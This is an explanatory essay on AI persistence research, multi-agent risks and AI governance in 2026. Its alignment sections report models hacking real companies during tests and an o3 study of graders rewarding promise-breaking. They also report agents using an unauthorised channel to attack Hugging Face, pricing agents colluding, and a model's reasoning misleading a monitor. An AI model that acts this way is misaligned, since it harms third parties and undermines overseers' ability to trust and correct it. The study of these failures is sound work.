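Dell attributes the effect's persistence to land ownership and roads. The colonial government kept large estates out of the *mita* districts because it didn't want to compete with landowners for workers. Elsewhere, powerful landowners lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use to reach markets. After the *mita* ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal land ownership but didn't give peasants titles they could enforce, and other people took much of their land. If this is right, the effect lasted partly because governments mostly didn't build roads or issue land titles over the next two centuries or so. An effect can therefore last a very long time even when it is fairly easy to fix.

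### How much of it is noise?

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, thinks many such results may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so two unrelated variables can easily look related on a map. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly generated pairs of maps from random noise and found that one very often seemed to predict the other.

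Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the argument in a later paper with the same title. In one simulation they scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated independently but with realistic similarity between neighbours. Standard tests should find a significant relationship, meaning a t-statistic above about 2, in about 5% of simulations. The t-statistic was above 2 in 38% of them and above 4 in 8%. The tests go wrong because they count each town as separate evidence, when neighbouring towns are so similar that there are in effect only a few clumps.

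Conley and Kelly then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They removed broad geographical trends and treated each map as a handful of large regions. Only two remained significant at the 5% level. Dell's consumption result had a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the number of regions. They didn't retest the result for stunting.

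This test will miss many real effects, because with four regions a result needs a t-statistic of 3.2 to count as significant, compared with about 2 in an ordinary large sample. Conley and Kelly say that an insignificant effect may still exist, and that the data often can't settle the matter. But in *Understanding Persistence*, which covers 25 studies, Kelly reports that effects typically shrink by more than half after basic checks for geographical trends, and that careful research designs tend to do no better than naive ones.

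Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, questions these critiques. He accepts that misattribution and selective reporting are common, but concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should now study the conditions under which it breaks down. Another review, also called *Persistence* (2023), cites research on the children of immigrants, which suggests that parents may pass on some effects of the distant past. This research avoids part of Kelly's objection because the children now live in the same country, although the places their families came from are still geographically close to one another.

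The same review makes a rough guess that future studies will find that a difference of one standard deviation in some historical event would change the present outcome by about 0.11 standard deviations. In a simple regression, an effect of that size would explain only about 1% of the variation between places ($0.11^2 \approx 0.012$). The average could hide a few events with enormous effects, but it doesn't support the idea that early events *usually* determine what comes later. Whether such effects fade with time is still an open question, according to the review.

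### Famous cases and forgotten ones

The case studies have a different weakness, because people are more likely to write about cases that turned out to matter. Suppose early choices had lasting effects in 20 of 200 technologies. If historians write up 18 of those 20, because they make good stories, and 18 of the other 180, then half of the published cases show lasting effects, although the true rate is one in ten. The five cases above are all famous, so they can show that early choices *sometimes* have lasting effects, but not how often.

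Near misses are even harder to count. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The public didn't learn of it until the 1990s, and nobody knows how many similar incidents left no record. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* observes that societies eventually absorbed every past disruption, including nuclear weapons, into new institutions. But only a society that survived could make that observation, so it is weak evidence about how large the danger was.

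Judging whether an early choice mattered also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. This is easy for Japan's two grids, since one frequency would obviously have been simpler. For the Baruch Plan, historians have to guess what Stalin would have accepted, and a slightly different guess can change whether the plan looks like a missed chance or an empty gesture. Collier and Munck's *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017) treats a critical juncture as a hypothesis that may or may not fit a given episode. That approach seems right for all five cases, especially the British one, where specialists still disagree about how much wages rose.

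### Machines that take part in the next step

AI agents differ from every technology in these cases because they can act on their own and help design their successors. Power looms and dynamos could do neither. Some earlier software could also act on its own, such as the trading programs involved in the 2010 flash crash, but those programs didn't write their successors. Agents already do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

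Factory owners took decades to discover what electric motors were good for, which gave regulators, unions and engineers time to adapt too. That slow pace is the most reassuring part of the historical record. If AI agents do some of the adapting themselves, mistakes may stay small for less time, though it's unclear how much less.

If agents help to train and test later agents, a flaw in one generation might carry over into the next, and replacing the old system wouldn't remove it. The flaws of group drive, by contrast, ended when the old buildings were replaced. Agents might also behave differently during a test, which inspectors never had to worry about with CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, although some manufacturers cheated. But agents could speed up some corrections, for instance by searching for substitutes or checking records for signs of cheating.

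### What early action bought

None of the five cases supports the strongest version of the turning-point claim, in which a few years determine whether a whole society does well. The early choices that lasted settled narrower matters, such as the frequency of a power grid or who can sue whom. Britain's political order in 1800 affected far more people, but it had developed over centuries and did not result from a decision about machines.

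The cases support acting early where harm accumulates and nobody can undo it. CFCs are the clearest example, and published model weights resemble them because neither can be recalled. Nuclear arsenals are an intermediate case because governments have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, but no agreement has come close to removing them all. Where the damage stops once people change the rule, as with factory hours, waiting does less harm in the long run, though workers still suffer greatly in the meantime.

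Early rules also did better when they didn't depend on getting the details right. A rule for electric factories written in 1900 would have covered motors turning steam-age shafts. The Montreal negotiators got the size of the cut wrong, but it hardly mattered because they had agreed on how to change it. In 1996, Congress wrote a rule that was sensible for message boards but gave nobody the job of revisiting it. Two examples don't prove that review clauses work, and the ozone treaty had other advantages. But a review clause takes little effort to add and is useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

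Four years between reviews was fine for refrigerators, whose chemistry changed slowly, but AI companies can release several generations of agents in that time. Reviews of AI would have to follow the release of much more capable models instead of a fixed schedule.

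## Whether aligning individual AI systems keeps society stable

A review after each release would normally test the new model alone, as developers already do when they check whether a system lies, cheats or helps with dangerous requests. Society could be unstable even if every system passed, because agents also affect one another and the things people share. But not all current systems pass, and some failures are serious.

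### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking ability. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it to them. The usual safeguards were off, as is normal in such tests.

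Anthropic's judgement got harsher as it investigated. In July it had described three of the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been too ready to believe this. It faulted them for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

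The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly claimed that nothing was real. Anthropic reran it from several points in the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, though in most reruns it carried on.

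Each run involved one model working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but its first scan selected only about 9 million of them for closer review, so the failure rate may be higher than the search suggests. In a simulated test modelled on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which makes the 30% hard to interpret.

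CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (both 2026) describe similar incidents, which Meta and Google confirmed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, but its tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

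### Honest when honesty is graded

A test can miss a fault in a model that has learned what testers reward. Developers train models partly with automated graders that score each answer. A model that follows its developers' intentions scores well, but so does one that has only learned which answers the grader scores highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish these two kinds of model.

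The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. If a model follows its grader, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing should break the promise more often.

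| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader far more closely. But when both versions believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises. An ordinary honesty test, where a model can guess what earns a good score, might therefore rank the late version as more honest.

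These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the model is now old, so the percentages don't describe current products. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. Højmark and colleagues still expect the problem to grow as developers do more of this kind of training. They warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings.

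### Ten farms and one aquifer

Suppose developers fixed all this, and every agent faithfully served its user. Ten farms share an aquifer that rain refills by 100 units a year, with another 200 in reserve. Each farm's agent draws 12 units a year because that is best for its crops. Together they take 120, so the reserve shrinks by 20 a year. After ten years, each farm has had 120 units in total and the reserve is gone. Seawater then seeps in and makes the aquifer useless.

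If every agent drew 10 units, the water would last indefinitely, and each farm would be better off from the thirteenth year. But if only one agent cuts back, the loss slows only to 18 units a year. The aquifer then lasts about eleven years, and that agent's farm gets 111 units instead of 120. An agent that cuts back gets its own user more water in the long run only if at least five of the other nine farms also cut back.

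These agents all understand their instructions and none has a hidden goal, so making one more loyal to its user wouldn't help. Putting a meter on every pump and penalizing overuse would help.

One could define alignment to include doing what society intends, so that an agent that drains an aquifer isn't aligned. Under that definition, nobody can tell whether an agent is aligned by examining it alone, because drawing 12 units per farm is harmless with eight farms but ruinous with ten. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, because "misalignment" could then explain almost any failure.

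### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, would classify the aquifer as a case of conflict. They define conflict as any outcome among agents with different goals that could be better for some without being worse for others. This includes wars and Acemoglu's two bargaining agents, which refuse every price the other would accept. They cite GovSim, a test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

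Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American practice, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although each model followed a sensible rule.

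Agents collude when they cooperate where society wants them to compete, such as when two shops' pricing agents keep prices high. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language-model agents colluded or divided up markets without explicit instructions.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. The same progress could make conflict and collusion worse, because an agent that is better at serving its own user is also better at taking advantage of everyone else. So waiting for more capable agents is a reasonable plan only for miscoordination.

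### The crash of May 2010

Trading software has already failed collectively, faster than people could react. On 6 May 2010, a program started selling many American stock-index futures for an investment fund. It matched its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. According to a joint report by American regulators, high-speed trading programs then passed the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest that afternoon, but soon regained most of the loss.

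Each of these programs was doing roughly what its owner wanted. (Prosecutors later also blamed a British trader's deceptive orders, and economists still disagree about how much each cause mattered.)

An automatic safeguard paused the futures market for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share. Within about five weeks regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast, and they later added limits on how far a price could move. But on one day in August 2015 these safeguards produced nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder to price many investment funds.

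*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash as a warning about AI agents that trade with one another. The crash is also an encouraging case of repair, but the conditions were favourable because shares trade through exchanges, which keep records, can stop the market and can cancel a sale. Agents that deal directly with one another across thousands of companies may have no equivalent. Harms such as a blackout or a ruined aquifer also cannot be reversed the way a trade can.

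### What happens when researchers put agents together

Experiments give some evidence on whether good behaviour in one agent carries over to a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude Opus 4.1 agents with teams built from the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a business plan in a situation based on a real case where American regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. The teams' plans were more effective but less ethical. Human raters gave them an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, against 0.72 for the single agents' plans.

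Single agents refused such requests more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated ethics scores. Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the rest. An agent that had to produce only financial projections tended not to consider who might get hurt. Colleagues ignored agents that raised ethical concerns and then dropped them from later emails.

With Opus 4.5, a better model, the gap nearly disappeared for the business plans and for a hospital task that required weighing the cost of treatment against missed cases of sepsis. In a news recommendation task, single agents and teams behaved better by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap remained. The two GPT models tested showed little or no gap. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", but their results show that better training of individual models can sometimes make a team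 behave better.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied peer pressure instead of divided work. In groups of 50 agents, they repeatedly picked one, told it what the others thought, and asked it to choose between two opinions, A and B. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing A closely followed

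$$P(m)=\frac{1}{2}\left\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

where $m$ runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The agents' tendency to conform is $\beta$, and $h$ is their own lean towards A.

For example, when $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 4% of the time, so a group can stay with B even though its members lean towards A. With $\beta$ still at 2, a majority for B will break down by itself only if agents would choose A at least about 74% of the time in an evenly divided group.

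De Marzo and colleagues estimate that such a trap is possible for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. In one experiment, they added 35 agents that never changed their answer to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after the 35 left. Thirty-five is not a small number next to 50, though the paper's abstract says "small numbers" of hostile agents can do this. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

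In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group opposes its members' usual opinion, often on a contested political question. The agents also had no memory and exchanged no arguments. But their conformity resembles what happened in the real coordinated attack that Bengio described to the Security Council.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were supposed to work separately. According to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the case, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Großmann quotes one agent that acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it." The case shows that once other agents have crossed a boundary, an agent that recognises it may cross it too. It can't show that well-aligned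 agents start to misbehave when they are among others, because these agents were evidently not well aligned to begin with.

Anthropic tested its own models in a simulation of the Hugging Face case that included notes from other agents about the attack. None of the eight standard models attacked. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation was much simpler than the real case, but the result suggests that aligning individual agents gives a group some protection.

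Collusion seems easier to disrupt than conformity in some markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits highly set prices about 22% above the competitive level in groups of two, 36% in groups of three, and only 3% in groups of five. Pairing a language-model agent with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion. So competition authorities might achieve more by keeping many different sellers in a market than by inspecting each seller's agent.

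*Sticky Collusion* (2026) is less reassuring. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, the competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. Three of five two-firm markets settled into collusion, and prices in the other two stayed above even the monopoly level. In a separate market with five sellers, erasing the sellers' memories didn't change the price, because they matched the prices in the public record of trades. Prices in that market were near or below the competitive level in all but one session, so customers mostly weren't overpaying. But the result suggests that a bad pattern could also persist after every agent that started it has been replaced.

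### Markets, courts and journals for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want people to design markets for agents before such markets emerge by accident. They classify agent economies by how easily trouble can spread between them and the human economy. A completely sealed economy would be safe but useless, so they suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for money. No single company can create these barriers, because its rivals' agents would go on trading without them.

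They also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget. Each agent bids for what its user values most, and ideally nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. This could divide the aquifer's water fairly, but it would save the aquifer only if somebody first limited the amount on sale to 100 units a year and stopped anyone from pumping more. Tomašev and colleagues admit that equal budgets don't make agents equally capable, so a user with a better agent could still come out ahead.

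Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who are all affiliated with Google, call for "institutional alignment" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They want AI agents to have defined roles, with people and AI systems checking one another. A court works in a similar way, because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. For example, a labour ministry's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

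Such checks work better when the checkers make different mistakes. If three AI checkers each miss one harmful action in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when they are copies of one model and miss the same actions. The model being checked can also mislead a checker. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

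Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, takes this problem into account. His seven principles ask institutions to:

- make those who benefit from shared resources contribute to them
- keep authority accountable and open to challenge
- separate functions that need different standards, such as judging whether a finding is sound and whether it is important
- preserve independent judgement, for instance by choosing reviewers built on different models
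- reward criticism and correct errors
- leave people in charge of the goals
- revise the rules as evidence comes in

Törnberg applies these principles to science. In one proposal, anyone who runs research agents would earn credits when the agents review papers and spend credits to submit papers. Unlike arXiv's cap on submissions, this would add reviewing capacity. It could also encourage careless reviews, so he suggests reviewing the reviews. Reputation and punishment are less effective with agents because they are easy to copy or replace, so an identifiable person or organisation would have to be responsible for them.

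Törnberg wants researchers to test whether rules devised for people work for agents by putting matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Such experiments are already starting. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares three versions of a two-firm market: one without rules, one in which each agent's instructions forbid collusion, and one with outside enforcement. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and vote on laws written as short computer programs. Both experiments are very small, though, and an institution that works for a handful of agents may fail with millions of them.

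### Can institutions hold if the strongest systems are misaligned?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a statement that Großmann quotes, wants a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". People who take this view can accept everything above about aquifers and cartels and still consider it secondary. The design of the rules hardly matters if the strongest systems are badly misaligned and can defeat the people and programs enforcing those rules, for example by tampering with water meters or preventing anyone from collecting fines.

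This reply is harder to dismiss after the break-ins, and after recent models easily defeated the UK security institute's hardest test network. Human institutions cope with dishonest members partly because no member is much stronger than all the rest. They would lose that advantage with a group of AI systems far more capable than their overseers, especially if the systems also did the overseeing.

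Großmann doubts that we should wait for a solution to alignment. He argues that people disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and that their values change, partly because of AI. Even with a fixed target, he notes, no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently complex system will always meet it. Rare failures also add up. If agents made one serious mistake per million actions and took ten million actions a day, they would make about ten serious mistakes a day.

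The theoretical limits are less damaging than they sound. No general procedure can certify ordinary computer programs either, but banks and airlines depend on them and use testing, backups and support staff to manage failures. Großmann accepts that narrow guarantees are possible and that approximate alignment is good enough for many uses. His objection is strongest where one failure could be catastrophic, but the institute's demand for better alignment is also most persuasive there.

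The two positions are more compatible than they look. Institutions can work with imperfectly aligned agents as long as the most capable ones accept correction and report honestly, even when they aren't being evaluated. For weaker systems, the limits on access and spending that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can make up for a good deal of misalignment. Alignment is therefore necessary for systems that could defeat their overseers, and less necessary for those that people can reliably contain.

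Aligning individual AI systems isn't enough for either kind. The ten farm agents were perfectly faithful, and they still ruined the aquifer. A breakthrough in alignment would make it much easier to enforce a limit on pumping, but the farmers would still have to agree on one while there was water left.

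## Whether companies and governments can agree on rules in time

The farmers could at least measure how much water was left, but people who want rules for AI agents have to agree on limits before most of the effects have appeared. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei gave as his reason for not pushing for laws sooner. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but by the time people know what needs changing, jobs, investments and habits depend on it. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

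Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. That doesn't always mean acting early, and it often rules out strict early bans.

### What a cheap early measure is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can require every company that runs AI agents in an essential service to keep a tested way of working without them, at a total cost of $3 billion. There is a 20% chance that the agents will do serious harm, and nobody will know whether they do for five years. Removing them at that point would cost $10 billion if the companies have kept their fallback and $60 billion if they haven't.

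Waiting has an expected cost of 20% of $60 billion, or $12 billion. With the rule, the expected cost is $3 billion plus 20% of $10 billion, or $5 billion. Banning the agents from the start would avoid all the harm, but would be much worse than doing nothing if it meant giving up $30 billion of benefits.

More generally, the measure is worth its cost $c$ if

$$p\,q\,(L-E) > c$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm and $q$ is the chance that the government would use the fallback if it needed to. $L$ is the cost of removing the agents without the measure, and $E$ is the cost with it. The example assumes that $q$ is 1, so the left side is $10 billion.

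Waiting is better if harm is less than 6% likely, if $L$ is below $25 billion because companies could easily rebuild the old way of working, or if $q$ is below 30%. The last could easily happen if a minister had to switch off a popular service on disputed evidence, so a fallback may be worth little unless someone has both the authority and the nerve to use it.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

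A developer may skip even a cheap precaution if taking it means falling behind rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its common name, the prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. But many people at these companies seem to be in a more hopeful position, in which they would prefer that everyone held back and mainly fear being the only one to do so. In the invented payoffs below, higher is better and A's payoff comes first.

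| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A prefers to hold back if it is certain that B will too, since 4 is better than 3, and prefers to race if it is certain that B will race. If A thinks B will hold back with probability $x$, holding back is worth $4x$ on average and racing is worth $3x + 2(1-x)$, so A holds back only if $x$ is more than two-thirds. Two companies that both want a slowdown will therefore race if each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back.

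Verification reduces how sure A must be that B will hold back. Suppose inspectors catch a racing company nine times in ten, early enough for its rival to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. Holding back against a racer is now worth 1.8 on average instead of 0, and racing against a company that holds back is worth 2.1 instead of 3. A then needs to be only about 10% sure that B will hold back. If inspectors catch just half of all cheating, A has to be 40% sure.

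Inspection can make holding back worthwhile even in a true prisoner's dilemma. If a company scores 5 by racing while its rival holds back, then without inspection no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile. With the better inspectors, about 11% trust is enough. These results depend on catching cheats early, which gets harder as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

Developers have slowed down on their own, but not by much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that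 the company also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Competition probably explains much of the difference between the two waiting periods.

### The July letter and the November plan

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Notebookcheck explained that the signers wanted a slowdown that others could verify,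 so they were in effect asking for the inspectors in the example above.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined a law. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His proposal has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model, including those they use only internally.
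- The government could block training runs as well as releases, which were all that his June proposal covered.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as examiners do in banks.
- A new model could not help build its successor until 60 to 90 days had passed.
- An agency would stop models that reached dangerous levels of ability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is the most original part. However fast AI research becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four. So the rule would hardly affect a company that builds one new model every six months, but it would greatly slow a fast loop of self-improvement. The rule doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last, and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

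Amodei's rivals agree with him only in part. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But as Parekh points out, they proposed no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter.

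Sacks's objection depends on whom the law would cover. A rule for companies that spend over a billion dollars a year on frontier research would spare almost every start-up. The waiting period should also set back the leader more than it sets back companies trying to catch up. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives a better reason for suspicion. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim judged it much weaker than an existing bipartisan bill, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed something far stricter. He may have listened to the critics, but legislators should compare the company's next draft with the essay.

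In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting any leading company set the terms. He accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection because a public agency would decide when to stop a model. The plan would meet the objection more fully if people outside the industry also chose the tests.

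### Promises that companies can take back

Anthropic's record shows how weak a voluntary promise can be. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitments and objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

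Anthropic's decision is understandable given the payoff table, in which a company that pauses while its rivals race gets the worst result. But dropping the promise gave rivals less reason to expect restraint, a downside that a company considering only its own position will tend to ignore.

The White House has tried a collective promise by AI companies. On 29 September, six leading companies signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They promised "four layers of controls and auditing". In December, the government's AI task force set the accord's first deadlines. Each company must set up a team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing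 the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

An auditor that a company chooses and pays can still find problems. But the findings will not change the race between companies unless they reach rivals or a regulator, because otherwise each company knows only that it has been careful itself.

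### What binds whom in December 2026

The table compares the main laws and proposals. "Developer" means the company that trains a model, not the business or public office that uses it.

| Measure | What it binds | When it starts | Does it reach agents already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Developers that volunteer, with export controls behind it | June 2026 | Yes, officials have forced models off the market |
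| California, SB 53 | Large developers: safety plans, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | Through incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million: safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Through incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers: similar duties and yearly independent audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Through reports and audits of developers |
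| FRONTIER Act | Developers: independent evaluation, no binding federal safety standards | Not law | Through incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Developers: government approval before release | Not law | Mainly covers new models |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers: government tests, liability, limits on growth in ability | Not law; mostly 18 months after passage | Yes, through liability |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, and high-risk uses | In stages from 2025 | In part |
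| China's draft export controls | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Draft; exporters must already register | No, unless someone exports them |

California's law also protects whistleblowers, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' report *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These are inexpensive measures of the kind the example supported. They give officials information but don't determine how officials should use it. None of them imposes new duties on those who use agents, such as the benefits office in the earlier example.

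The federal testing framework began with a June executive order that encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two strongest models for several weeks, and it later had OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reported. Lawfare concluded that the country has a licensing system in practice. So far, these improvised interventions have restrained American developers more visibly than any statute. Their main weakness is secrecy. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers can't easily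 tell what would get a model blocked.

Congress is much slower. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest, would also place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican backer.

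Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. All three proposals will have to be reintroduced in January, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, which would be quick, most of its measures would start in January 2029. Democrats will have majorities in both houses, but they will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

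The European Union acted first but is now behind schedule. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems in use before the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2030.

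China's draft, published on 16 October, mainly concerns technology exports, so it would do little to control how agents behave. According to AsiaOne, it would control the export of certain models, agents and computing clusters. It would not cover foreigners who use Chinese AI through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public. Meanwhile, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

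### How an early rule can go wrong

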